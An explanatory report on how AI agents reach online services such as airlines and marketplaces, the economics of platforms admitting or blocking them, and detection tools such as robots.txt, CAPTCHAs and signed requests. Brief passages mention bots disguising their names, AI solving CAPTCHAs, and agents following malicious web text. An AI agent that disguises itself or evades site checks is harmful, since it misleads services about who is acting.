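# Who controls AI agents' access to online services, and what that means for safety

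## What an AI agent needs from a service, and who can refuse it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by operating other software, such as websites and accounts. While a chatbot can list cheaper flights, an agent can also sign in to the airline's site, change the booking and pay for it, if the airline and several other companies allow it. A service is the site, app or account system in which the agent acts, and an agent provider is the company that supplies the agent to users, such as OpenAI or Meta.

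Agents of this kind reached a large public in autumn 2026. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September, and on 21 October it told investors that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up an agent (Rijo, 2026, *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*). On 29 September OpenAI launched Dots, agents that each have their own cloud computer (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). On 2 December it extended Dots from its most expensive subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus. By then Dots could sign in to websites through a password manager, and Plus subscribers in the US were getting Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

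For most of the internet's history, the person who held an account also operated it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) starts its economic model of access disputes from the fact that this can no longer be assumed. For example, a traveller may already have the right to change her own flight, but it is unsettled whether she may have a program do it for her. A user-authorised agent is one that works in a person's account with that person's permission, whether or not the service has agreed. Zhang and Xu explain that outsiders find it hard to judge a service's refusal because a ban on automation can protect the service against fraud and overload but can also shield its business model from intermediaries that its customers would like to use.

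### One booking, four routes

Suppose the traveller has to fly home a day early and finds the airline's first offer too expensive. She asks an agent to find a cheaper flight, change the booking and pay the difference. The agent needs current fares from the airline, the airline's recognition that it may change this booking, a function that makes the change, and a way to pay. It can get these in four ways, and the airline sees something different in each.

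The airline may offer an official channel through an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that a service has agreed to answer from other programs, such as looking up fares or changing a booking. A connector packages these requests so that an agent can call them, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for telling a model which functions are available. The agent provider's servers usually send the request. Typically, the traveller signs in once on the airline's own page, and the airline issues a token, a string of characters that represents her consent. The airline can then identify both the program and the customer it acts for, and the agent never handles her password.

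Such a token can carry a scoped permission, which is a revocable authorisation that covers only listed actions, amounts or periods. For example, Fast Company Middle East reported that a user who links Muse to email chooses whether it may only read messages or also send them, and can withdraw the access at any time. For the flight, the permission might cover changes to this one booking, up to $150, until midnight.

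Connectors can link OpenAI's Dots agents to thousands of apps, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*. They are also more reliable than clicking. On an ordinary web page, according to Galilee, Papper and Galloni in *Building an open Agentic Internet*, an agent reads the page's code, guesses which button is the right one and simulates a click, which can fail if the layout has changed since the agent last looked. Their employer, Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic, supports a newer standard called WebMCP, which lets a page declare its functions to an agent in the browser. The functions run inside the session the user already has open. But an agent can call only the functions that a service has chosen to write, and an airline may well publish fares this way and leave out changes to bookings.

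Without a connector, the agent can work in the traveller's own browser. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes an extension that lets ChatGPT click and type in the user's regular Chrome, including on sites where the user has already signed in. The requests come from her laptop, over her home connection, with her existing cookies, the small files a site uses to recognise a returning browser. She hands over no new credentials. The airline sees a returning customer on her usual machine, though the clicks may come at an unusual pace. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a variant that also runs on the user's machine but keeps separate cookies, so she has to sign in again there.

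A remote browser runs on the agent provider's computers instead. Muse uses one on a dedicated virtual machine, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), and OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes another, which it calls a "cloud browser". When OpenAI's browser reaches the airline's sign-in page, it pauses, and the traveller types her username and password into a form that passes them directly to the remote browser. OpenAI states that the model cannot see them and that ChatGPT does not store them, but the signed-in session stays on OpenAI's machine until it expires or she clears it. Muse keeps credentials in secure storage and uses them without showing them to the agent, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*. The airline receives a valid password from an unknown computer in a data centre, which is roughly what it would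 receive if someone had stolen the password. Whose machine sends the request also matters legally, and courts have had to consider it.

Last, the agent can control the screen. It takes screenshots, locates the controls, then moves the pointer and types. This lets it use installed apps that have no connector and no website. The airline's app sends its usual requests from the traveller's own computer under her usual sign-in, so the airline's servers may be able to detect the agent only by the timing of its input. On a phone, this method works only if the operating system lets one app read and press another app's controls.

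Agents switch between these routes. ChatGPT, for example, may use a connected app when one can do the job directly and its cloud browser when none can. So if an airline declines to build a connected app, the agent may still use the airline's website.

### Where the task can stop

In this report, a gatekeeper is any party that can stop an agent from reaching a service or users, which is broader than the definition in EU law. The traveller's request passes several gatekeepers before the airline can accept or refuse it.

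The first company that can refuse is the AI model's supplier. It can train the model to decline certain tasks, or stop selling it to an agent provider that has no model of its own. OpenAI supplies both the model and the agent, and its product rules have blocked some tasks. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* ruled out sign-ins and payments, so the traveller would have received only a list of fares. On 25 August, OpenAI lifted the ban on sign-ins, as Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reported. The agent now asks for confirmation before it books or pays and, by default, before it opens a website for the first time. The traveller can stop the task at any of these points.

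The agent also needs access to the traveller's device. An app store can reject the agent's app, and a browser maker can restrict what an extension may do. On a Mac, screen control needs two permissions, Screen Recording and Accessibility. The traveller grants them, but Apple decides whether macOS offers them. An agent provider can also refuse a service, because it often runs the connector directory, the list from which users add connectors to the agent. If it refuses the airline's connector, the airline can't reach customers who book through that agent.

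A network company often filters traffic between the agent and the airline's website on the site owner's behalf. The largest is probably Cloudflare, which handles about 20% of web traffic, according to an estimate in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026). It can block an agent before any request reaches the airline's servers, or admit one that proves its identity by signing its requests. Cloudflare also sells tools that sites use to identify, admit and charge agents, so it has a commercial interest in how the traffic flows, although Galilee and colleagues call it a neutral layer.

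The airline can block the agent at the first page or at sign-in, ask for a code that only the traveller's phone receives, or deny it access to the function for changing bookings. OpenAI says that "each website ultimately decides whether to allow cloud browser traffic", and warns that a site may block ChatGPT even though the site works normally in the user's own browser. Many sites make little use of this power. DataDome, which sells protection against bots, sent ten kinds of automated test visitor to 21,491 popular websites, and Rijo (2026) reported in September, in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, that 65.3% of the sites let all ten through. But a site that lets a test bot load a page may still stop an agent from signing in or changing a booking.

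Even when the airline accepts the change, the card network or the traveller's bank can decline the charge. In a July 2026 interview in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, argued that agents could not take a full part in the online economy because payments and liability remained unsolved. Wallet has since partly solved the payment problem for some American users.

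Some of these gatekeepers are easier to avoid than others. A remote browser doesn't need permission from the traveller's operating system, and screen control doesn't need a listing in a connector directory. But the model supplier, the airline and whoever handles the payment can refuse the agent on all four routes.

### Agents and crawlers

Much of the software that services already block consists of crawlers and scrapers rather than agents. *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), from HUMAN Security, a company that sells bot detection, sorts AI-driven traffic by purpose. Training crawlers copy pages in bulk to build models. Scrapers fetch specific, current facts, such as today's fares, for an AI product's answers. Agents navigate pages, fill in forms and complete transactions. In December 2025, crawlers made up 74% of the AI-driven traffic that HUMAN observed,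 scrapers 24% and agents 1.7%.

A crawler needs no account. It takes content for its operator's purposes, and the site gets whatever the operator chooses to give in return. The traveller's agent uses permissions she already holds, and if the airline blocks it, the airline may lose a sale. Zhang and Xu base the distinction on the user's authority. A user's right to delegate, as they define it, would not cover scraping, bypassing the puzzles sites use to screen out bots, or anything the user could not do by hand. This right also differs from data portability, which concerns moving data out of a service, and from API access, where the service sets the terms.

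In the flight task, the agent behaves much like a scraper while it compares fares on public pages, and it becomes visibly someone's representative only when it signs in. Most agent activity still happens before sign-in. In HUMAN's data for October 2026, which Rijo summarised, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% to checkout. Microsoft's analytics service Clarity found that 25% of agent sessions reached checkout, a figure that Packer cites. The two results are compatible because one session contains many requests, but read separately they give very different impressions of what agents do.

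### How much traffic is automated

Headline figures vary for similar reasons. In the 30 days to 28 November 2026, Packer's detection service recorded 9.8 million visitors to its customers' sites. Bots made up 44% of them, and agents browsing for a person made up 0.2%, or about one in 300 visitors excluding bots. According to Osmonbekov, Cloudflare put bots at 57.5% of webpage requests in June, and the French technology group Thales put automated traffic at 53% in its 2026 report. The data firm 51Degrees put the figure at 13% in September, but it counted only AI bots (Benjamin, 2026, *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*).

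Packer attributes most of the gap between his figure and Cloudflare's to which visitors each company counts. His tool detects only browsers that run JavaScript, the code that makes pages interactive, whereas Cloudflare's headline figure includes every page fetch, even those by simple programs. For requests in JSON, a data format that more capable programs use, Cloudflare's figure is 39%, close to Packer's. Counting requests also inflates the share attributed to software that makes many of them. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the engineer Sandi Besen notes that one question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches.

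No company sees the whole web, and both samples overrepresent sites whose owners already suspect a bot problem. Packer's sample is also small, covering a few dozen customers. His 0.2% could be too low, because agents running in a user's own browser can be mistaken for the user. Some of these agents can be detected, and HUMAN attributed 5.2% of October's agent requests to an OpenAI extension for Chrome. Growth in agent traffic is easier to establish than its level. HUMAN counted 2.6 times as much agent traffic in October as in September, and roughly eight times as much as in August. Packer doubts, though, that a few months of growth from almost nothing is enough to predict what comes next.

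Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of those October requests, so a decision to refuse one or two companies' agents already affects most people who use an agent. Can a service, or a company with its own agent, use the power to refuse to keep rivals away from customers who would have chosen them? If the agent moves the traveller's booking to the wrong day, does the traveller, the agent provider, the airline or the bank bear the cost? Can the permissions, filters and payment checks that stop a useful agent also stop a harmful one, when both may have a valid password?

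## Why platforms admit some agents and block others

Whether a service gains by admitting an agent depends largely on how the service earns its money. The airline in the flight example sells its own seats to passengers. Amazon's marketplace and the review site Yelp are platforms, which bring together two or more groups, such as buyers and sellers, and set the terms on which they meet. A platform can charge each group a different price, and often charges one group nothing. Shoppers search a marketplace for free, while sellers pay a commission on each sale and pay extra for a prominent place in the results. An agent that shops for a person may bring in the commission but not the extra payment. The economic theory of two-sided markets helps explain why some platforms admit such agents and others block them.

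### Why it matters which side pays

In a two-sided market, a platform serves two groups, each of which values the platform more when the other is present. Gamers want a console with many games, and developers write games for a console with many gamers. Rochet and Tirole (2005), in *Two-Sided Markets*, considered that description too loose, because almost every market needs both buyers and sellers. Under their stricter test, a market is two-sided if the number of transactions changes when the platform moves part of its charge from one side to the other while keeping the total charge per transaction the same.

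Value-added tax fails this test because the shop adjusts its price so that it and the customer each end up with the same amount of money, whichever of them the law collects the tax from. Card payments usually pass, because card networks have often forbidden shops to charge cardholders more. A shop that faces a higher card fee then can't recover it from the cardholders, and may stop taking the card.

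Many platforms therefore treat one side as a source of profit and the other as a cost. Examples in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2002) include console makers, which lost money on consoles and earned it back from game developers; free television, which charged advertisers instead of viewers; and shopping malls, which charged the shops and gave shoppers free parking.

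The same paper works out the best split for a monopoly platform. Suppose the platform charges buyers pᵇ per transaction and sellers pˢ, and each transaction costs it c. (The small letters mark the side and are not powers.) If either price rises, fewer people on that side take part. The number of transactions is proportional to the share of buyers willing to pay pᵇ multiplied by the share of sellers willing to pay pˢ, and profit is that number times the margin, pᵇ + pˢ − c. Profit is highest when

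pᵇ + pˢ − c = pᵇ/ηᵇ = pˢ/ηˢ

Here ηᵇ is the buyers' elasticity, the percentage by which their participation falls when their price rises by 1%, and ηˢ is the sellers'. Suppose each transaction costs the platform $1 and, at the prices that maximize its profit, the elasticities are 1 for buyers and 2 for sellers. For each transaction, buyers then pay $0.50, sellers pay $1, and the platform keeps $0.50 after covering its cost.

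The side with the higher elasticity pays more, even though an ordinary monopolist charges more to customers who are less sensitive to price. Both sides respond equally to a one-cent change, because if moving a cent from one side to the other still increased the number of transactions, the platform would move it. The sellers' elasticity is higher because elasticity measures the response to a percentage change, and 1% of the sellers' price is twice as many cents as 1% of the buyers' price.

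In their 2005 paper, Rochet and Tirole rewrote the condition in a form that is more useful for thinking about agents:

[pᵇ − (c − pˢ)] / pᵇ = 1/ηᵇ

This is the usual markup formula for a monopolist, with c − pˢ in place of the cost c. When a buyer leaves, the platform saves the cost of the transaction but loses the seller's payment. In the example, the seller's $1 covers the whole cost, so serving the buyer effectively costs nothing. If the seller paid only $0.40, serving the buyer would effectively cost $0.60, and the platform would want to charge her more.

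The economist Mark Armstrong modelled platforms that charge people for joining rather than for each transaction, which suits newspapers and other media better. Rochet and Tirole restate that model, and its price for the buyers' side comes to

Aᵇ = Cᵇ − vˢNˢ + mᵇ

where Aᵇ is the joining fee and Cᵇ the cost of serving one buyer. The term vˢ is what one more buyer is worth to each seller, Nˢ is the number of sellers, and mᵇ is a markup that is larger when few buyers would leave over a higher fee. For a newspaper, the "buyers" are readers and the "sellers" are advertisers. If many advertisers value each extra reader highly, vˢNˢ is large and the paper may sell for less than it costs to print.

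Neither formula describes what is best for users. In the 2002 model, a monopolist choosing the split ignores the average benefit that each side creates for the other, while a planner who only had to cover costs would take it into account. So a platform can profit from turning agents away even if buyers and sellers together would be better off with them.

### When software replaces the shopper's attention

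A marketplace makes some of its money from shoppers' attention. When a shopper scrolls through search results, sellers pay for the chance that she will click on a sponsored listing. That chance is part of vˢ in Armstrong's formula, and the sellers' payments help fund the free search. If she instead tells an agent to buy the cheapest waterproof jacket in her size, and the agent ignores sponsored listings, sellers still want the order but have no reason to pay for the view. Her visit is then worth less to them, and the platform has less reason to let her in for free.

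The platform could recover the lost advertising revenue through a higher commission. But that would fall on every seller, including those who never advertised, and a seller who charges everyone the same price can't pass it on only to customers who use agents. The platform could instead charge agent providers for access, or block agents so that shoppers have to look at the page themselves.

Amazon earned $19.8 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, according to *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, by the market research firm eMarketer, which forecast $83.34 billion for the whole year. Agents put only part of that income at risk, because some of it comes from outside the shop, for example from commercials on Prime Video. eMarketer attributes Amazon's resistance to agents to its wish to control the shopping experience, including the ads that shoppers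 see. Agents also add a cost to Amazon's advertising business. In its lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop for its users, Amazon argued that it has to filter out page views by AI before it can bill advertisers.

Agents may also weaken a marketplace's hold over its sellers, even where it sells no advertising. Rochet and Tirole call using several platforms at once "multihoming". If most people with an American Express card also carry a Visa card, a shop can turn down American Express and still make the sale, which limits what American Express can charge shops. Shoppers can already compare marketplaces, but many don't bother because it takes time. An agent can check ten for every purchase. A seller who expects agents to find her jackets on a cheaper site has less reason to pay the highest commission.

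### A worked example

In this invented example, a marketplace earns $13 on each order that a person places, $8 from commission and $5 from advertising. On an agent's order it earns no advertising revenue and has $1 of extra costs, so it earns $7. If it admits agents and 30 of every 100 orders move from people to agents, it loses $6 on each of the 30, or $180. To earn more than before, it needs at least 26 agent orders, at $7 each, that it would not otherwise have had.

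A shop without advertising earns $8 on a human order and $7 on an agent's. If 30 of its orders move to agents, it loses $30 and needs 5 new agent orders to make up the loss. The marketplace also earns $7 on each agent order, but it needs agents to bring it about five times as many new customers.

An access fee narrows the difference. If the agent provider pays $2 per order, the marketplace earns $9 on each agent order, loses $120 on the orders that move to agents, and needs 14 new orders to make up the loss. The shop would now earn more from an agent's order than from a person's. At $6, the marketplace would earn the same from either. But if the agent provider passes the fee on to users, fewer of them will order, and if it absorbs the fee, it has a reason to send them to a shop with a lower one.

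So far the example assumes that blocking costs nothing, because all 100 customers would stay and place their own orders. Suppose instead that some of those who wanted to use an agent leave for a rival that admits it. Each of them takes $13 away from the marketplace. If n is the number of new orders that agents would bring and k is the number of orders lost by blocking, admission pays when

7n + 13k > 180

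Even if agents bring no new orders, the marketplace should admit them if at least 14 of the 30 customers would otherwise leave. The shop should admit them if 7n + 8k > 30, where n is the number of new orders and k is the number of customers who would otherwise leave. With no new orders, 4 departures are enough to meet that condition.

| | Marketplace with advertising | Shop without advertising |
|---|---|---|
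| Earned on a human order | $13 | $8 |
| Earned on an agent's order | $7 | $7 |
| Loss if 30 of 100 orders move to agents | $180 | $30 |
| New orders needed to gain | 26 | 5 |
| New orders needed with a $2 access fee | 14 | 0 |
| Departures that make blocking the worse choice, with no fee and no new orders | 14 | 4 |

Most of the public argument for admission is about the customers a platform loses by blocking agents. Ginzburg (2026), in *If you block an AI agent, you are teaching it to recommend*, warns businesses that agents they turn away don't complain but simply stop sending customers. Ginzburg runs an AI company and so has an interest in the answer. The warning is stronger for a small shop with many close substitutes than for a marketplace whose customers have prepaid for delivery and expect to find almost everything there. The loss also depends on competitors. If every rival blocks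 agents too, a platform loses almost no customers by blocking them. Once one large rival admits agents, the platforms that still block them lose more.

The example also greatly exaggerates the present scale. Packer's detection service estimated that agents made up about one in 300 visitors in November 2026, excluding bots. If orders moved in that proportion, a marketplace with 30,000 orders would see 100 move and lose $600 out of $390,000, about 0.15%. Companies probably don't block agents over sums that small. They may be acting on what they expect in a year or two, or trying to set terms before agent providers have enough users to set them instead.

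### The blocks and openings of autumn 2026

Amazon was the first to refuse. Bishop reported on 21 September that Amazon had asked Meta to remove it from Muse entirely and had then blocked the agent (*Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, 2026). Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent, and plans to block Google* (2026). The refusal fits a commercial explanation well, because Amazon has more advertising income to lose than other shops and probably loses fewer customers by blocking agents. However, its stated reasons were security, privacy and transparency.

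Shopify admitted Muse at the same time. Hutchinson (2026) reported on 22 September, in *Meta Muse partners with Shopify and gets blocked by Amazon*, that Muse can buy from all Shopify stores. Shopify provides the software that merchants use to run their own online shops, and it earns more when they sell more. It has no large marketplace of its own where shoppers would otherwise see sponsored listings, so it resembles the shop without advertising in the example.

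Google enrolled Shopify merchants in its agent checkout automatically, according to Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (The Verge), so a store's participation doesn't show that its owner chose to admit agents. eMarketer says smaller shops may welcome agents if the traffic turns into sales, but warns that this could set off a race to the bottom on price.

In October the disputes spread beyond retail. Neely, a technology adviser, lists several examples in a summary of a report The Verge published on 17 October. Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licence. Delta stops agents from booking tickets, and users described new blocks at the car-listing site Cars.com and the railway operator Amtrak. Some banks have also shut agents out of customer accounts, citing security.

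Yelp's licence roughly fits the theory of two-sided pricing. People read its reviews for free, and local businesses pay to advertise beside them. An agent that reads the reviews and names one restaurant uses the content without showing anybody an advertisement, so Yelp charges for access instead. Neely calls the policy "a price list, not a principle". It can also be read as an opening offer, since a site that lets agents in for free will find it hard to charge them later.

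Delta's ban on booking by agents is harder to explain this way. An airline sells its own seats and earns little from advertising in its search results, so it should resemble the shop that needs 5 new orders. But its website also offers seat upgrades, checked bags and a branded credit card, which a traveller is more likely to buy if she sees them. If the $5 in the example stands for any income that depends on a person looking at the page, the theory covers Delta too. But almost any refusal can then be made to fit, so the theory explains less. Delta might equally have banned booking because it is worried about fraud, or about agents that hold seats while they compare fares.

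Amtrak has no direct competitor on most of its routes, so it can block agents without losing many passengers to another railway. But it may not have meant to block them. In *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, Parvez (2026) distinguishes deliberate blocks from security measures and from cases where a site mistakes an agent for a scraper. These can all look the same to the user, so a report that Muse failed at Cars.com or Amtrak doesn't show that either company has a policy on agents.

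Companies other than Meta also face these obstacles. *Les sites web tel qu'Amazon, Delta et JPMorgan Chase ferment leurs portes*, a French account from October, lists OpenAI's Dots, xAI's Grok and an agent called Instinct among the agents affected. This counts against the idea that services are only retaliating against Meta. However, the press is far more likely to report a refusal by a famous company than a site where an agent works. In DataDome's test, nearly two thirds of popular sites let every kind of automated visitor through.

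### Costs that have nothing to do with advertising

Even a platform with no advertising could have good reasons to refuse an agent. The most obvious is fraud, because a sign-in from an agent's remote browser can look just like a thief's. A shop that loosens its checks to let Muse in may also let in thieves. Shops usually block a suspicious visitor's machine or network, but thousands of honest customers may share an agent provider's network with one dishonest customer.

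In November, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) described Cloudflare's broader version of this complaint. Cloudflare listed 14 problems that agents cause and argued that websites bear the cost of nearly all of them, because website operators see the agent but never the person behind it. Cloudflare has a commercial interest here, but its point about who bears the costs doesn't depend on that. Meta or OpenAI collects the subscription or gains the user, while the shop has to run the servers and investigate the suspicious order.

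Agents also add to platforms' server costs, because they look at many pages for each purchase. In HUMAN Security's October data, agents sent about 45 requests for product and search pages for every request at checkout. People also browse more than they buy, so that figure alone doesn't prove that agents cost more to serve. But an agent can keep browsing after a person would get bored and stop, and its provider has little reason to limit the load on another company's servers.

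Amazon has raised privacy objections against both Meta and Perplexity. The customer has agreed to let the agent into her account, but the account may also contain her sister's address, messages from sellers and a list of past gifts. Once the agent has read these pages, its provider may hold a copy that the shop can't control. Amazon also has a commercial interest in keeping its customers' purchase histories from other technology companies, including Meta, whose main business is advertising.

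Returns are another concern. If an agent orders the wrong size, the shop has to take the item back, inspect it and resell it, often at its own expense. The customer will probably call the shop, even if the agent made the mistake. Shops also want direct contact with customers for service as well as marketing, since they may need to warn a buyer about a recalled product or ask whether a substitute will do. Neely describes a related commercial worry, that an intermediary will answer the customer's questions, keep her data and take part of the margin.

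Costs like these can lead a company to block agents, just as lost advertising can. The shop that earns $8 on a human order would earn only $2 on an agent's order if fraud, returns and support added $6 to its cost instead of $1. If 30 orders moved from people to agents, the shop would lose $180, the same as the marketplace, and would need 90 new agent orders to break even. An outsider who sees only that both companies block agents can't tell which one is protecting its advertising.

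A shop could get better evidence by admitting agents for a random half of the customers who ask to use one, then using its own records to compare the two halves on fraud, returns, support calls, server costs and advertising income. Randomising matters because people who use agents today are probably unusual customers, who may return more goods or see fewer advertisements anyway. If agent orders cost the shop little more than human ones and the main difference was in advertising income, the security explanation would look weak.

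Without such a trial, the way a company blocks agents gives some clues about its motive. A company worried about fraud has most reason to guard sign-in, stored cards and checkout, and little reason to hide public product pages. A company worried about advertising has most reason to guard its search pages, where the sponsored listings appear. The conditions under which a company would admit an agent are another clue. Rijo reports that a site can now act against a single account behind a shared agent, using a scrambled user number that the agent passes along. If a shop refuses even an agent that identifies itself, supplies such a number and accepts limits on what it may do, concern about fraud doesn't fully explain the refusal. Amazon's request that Meta remove it entirely goes further than fixing one security flaw would require, although a company that distrusts how an agent handles passwords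 might want to keep the agent out until the provider fixes the problem.

A fee is also some evidence that Yelp's objection was about money, since paying Yelp doesn't make an agent any safer. But a paid licence usually comes with a contract, which can limit how many pages the agent reads, forbid it to keep copies and name somebody to hold responsible. To tell whether the money or these conditions mattered, one would need to know whether Yelp would admit an agent under the same conditions without the fee.

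The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that website operators block automated visitors because they fear losing advertising and licensing revenue, and that this blocking threatens useful tools such as automated price comparison. That motive is plausible for publishers, whose complaint about AI companies has been about money from the start. The claim needs more support for a shop or an airline that has to pay for fraudulent orders, since it may be blocking to prevent fraud.

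### What happened to publishers that blocked AI bots

News publishers faced a similar choice a few years earlier. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) studied 30 large news sites, including those of CNN, the *New York Times* and the BBC, from November 2022 to May 2024. About three quarters of them blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, mostly from mid-2023 onward. They used robots.txt, a text file in which a site asks particular bots to stay away, though compliance is voluntary.

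Because publishers began blocking at different times, Zhao and Berman could use a method called staggered difference-in-differences. They took the change in each publisher's weekly visits after it began blocking and subtracted the change over the same weeks at publishers that had not yet blocked or never did. The difference is the effect of blocking, provided that visits to the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. They looked at the 12 weeks before each block and the 6 weeks after it.

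Visits fell by about 7% in data from SimilarWeb, which estimates total visits to websites, with a confidence interval of about 1% to 13%. Data from Semrush, another traffic service, gave almost the same estimate, but the confidence interval just includes zero.

Some of the lost visits could have been visits by bots. To check this, Zhao and Berman used desktop browsing data from a panel of American households, recorded by the research company Comscore. Human visits fell by about 6%, but the interval runs from a fall of 14% to a rise of 2%. With a different statistical method, which builds a weighted comparison group for the blockers, the estimated fall was about 2%, again indistinguishable from zero. The evidence is therefore fairly good that blocking reduced total measured traffic, but only suggestive that it drove away human readers.

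The study also tested other explanations. Blockers and non-blockers had followed similar trends beforehand, and a recent fall in traffic did not predict which publishers would block. None of 50 tests using random false blocking dates for the publishers that blocked produced a fall as large as the real one. Of the 24 publishers in the main sample that eventually blocked AI bots, 19 changed nothing else in their robots.txt file around that time. But only six publishers never blocked, so comparisons late in the period rest on very few sites.

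The effect may not have lasted. When Zhao and Berman followed publishers for longer, the estimates stayed negative but became statistically insignificant after about 20 weeks. They also found no fall among smaller publishers. The estimate for sites ranked 101st to 500th by traffic was positive, at about 2%, but indistinguishable from zero. This could be because traffic estimates for small sites are poor, or because chatbots rarely mentioned those sites.

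Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned publishers less often after those publishers blocked AI bots, so fewer people thought of visiting them. Six weeks seems fast for this effect if the publishers blocked only training crawlers, because the pages those crawlers collect influence models that come out later. The explanation is more plausible if they blocked bots that fetch pages to answer a question on the spot. Lost links probably explain little of the fall in visits, because few readers arrived through links in chatbot answers before May 2024.

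Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024, but others have since gone further. Southern's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (2026) reports that by June 2026, Reuters and *Time* blocked all AI bots except those on an approved list. *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* (September 2026), by Zyte, which sells web scraping services, found that nearly four in ten of the world's top sites were closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt. The publishers may knowingly accept the lost traffic because, as Zhao and Berman note, a block can strengthen a publisher's position in later licensing negotiations. Yelp's policy towards agents follows the same reasoning.

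A shop can't estimate its own losses directly from this study. When a publisher blocks a crawler, readers can still visit the site, so any loss is indirect. But a shop that blocks an agent interrupts a particular purchase, which the customer may then complete herself or make elsewhere. The study also measured visits, while a shop would need to know about orders and the profit on them. It ended before agents that shop and book had many users.

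Retailers have less reason to block AI crawlers than AI agents. In Zhao and Berman's data, fewer than one in ten top retailers blocked AI crawlers, compared with more than half of news publishers. A shop has little to fear from a crawler that copies its product pages, because a chatbot that repeats them advertises its goods for free. A publisher has more to fear because its pages are its product. An agent is a greater threat to a retailer than a crawler is, because it can take over the shopper's visit, during which the shop would have sold advertising.

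## How services recognise, refuse and admit agents

An airline has to recognise an agent before it can refuse the agent or admit it on special terms. The oldest tools rely on the agent to describe itself honestly. Newer ones rely on cryptography or a permission the user has granted, and several were still drafts or prototypes in late 2026.

### Robots.txt and declared names

The oldest tool is robots.txt, a text file that many news publishers have used to tell AI crawlers to stay out. The site's owner lists bots by name and the parts of the site each should avoid, but nothing checks whether they comply. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the file's success since 1994 to its simplicity and to the large search engines' consistent compliance. Scrapers built to collect as much data as possible often ignore it.

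The names are also a weakness, because any program can put any name in its "user agent" string, the line in every request where a browser or bot identifies itself. Srinivasan (2026) notes in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* that a scraper can call itself Chrome or Googlebot, and that some AI companies have reportedly renamed their scrapers after sites blocked the old names. Amazon complains that Perplexity's Comet presents itself as ordinary Chrome. An agent may also have no user agent name that a site can list in robots.txt. According to Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, this is why Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use when it wanted to keep Muse out in September 2026.

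Even an obedient agent learns little from robots.txt, because the file covers pages and not actions. An airline can use it to ask bots to stay off its booking pages, but not to tell them that they may check seats and must get the traveller's approval before paying. The file can also stop matching what the site actually blocks. In August 2026 Cloudflare introduced a tool that automatically rewrites robots.txt to match a site's settings for AI bots (Cloudflare, *Say it once*, 2026).

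### Detection from behaviour

If visitors don't identify themselves truthfully, the site has to guess whether they are bots. Detection software compares signals such as the visitor's network address, browser details and click timing with the patterns of known bots. It then lets the visitor through, slows it down, shows it a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy only for people) or returns an error page.

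Browser details and CAPTCHAs are both becoming less useful for telling people from bots. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, explains that browsers' privacy protections now hide many of the details that detection software used, and that AI solves CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do. People who use a private window or a VPN, which hides their network address, therefore run into block pages meant for bots. Some sites respond by demanding an email address or a login. Mozilla also finds that sites can't distinguish an agent working for one customer from software abusing the site, so they block both.

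A stricter filter catches more agents but also turns away more people. Agents are still rare, at one in 300 visitors by Packer's estimate, so a filter that caught every agent but wrongly flagged 1% of people would turn away about three people for every agent. That may be one reason DataDome found so few popular sites with full bot protection.

### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth lets an agent prove that it is linked to a web address, so the site no longer has to trust the name the agent gives. Its current specification is a September 2026 draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the four-step method. Suppose the provider of the traveller's agent owns the domain agent.example.

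1. **Key publication.** The provider creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check them, in a file at a fixed location on agent.example.
2. **Signature.** When the agent requests a page from the airline, its software signs a short text. This text names the airline's host, the address of the key file, the key used, and the times at which the signature was made and will expire. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours.
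3. **Verification.** The airline, or a network filter in front of it, fetches the key file or uses a saved copy, picks out the right key and checks the signature. If someone has altered a signed detail, the check fails. If the file doesn't contain the key, the airline must not attribute the request to agent.example.
4. **Policy decision.** The airline now has an address it can rely on, and applies its own rules to it. It might admit the agent, limit how many pages it can load, or block it. It can also refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature.

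A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major stress that this "says nothing about who operates the Agent, whether the Agent is benign" or whether anyone authorised the request. In practice, the airline works out who runs the agent from the domain. If the key file is at the fixed location on a domain that the airline knows belongs to OpenAI, it can treat the key as OpenAI's. If the airline has never seen the domain before, it can only recognise the same party next time. Either way, the airline doesn't learn whether the traveller agreed to change her flight. An agent that has misread her instructions, or followed malicious text on a web page, still produces valid signatures.

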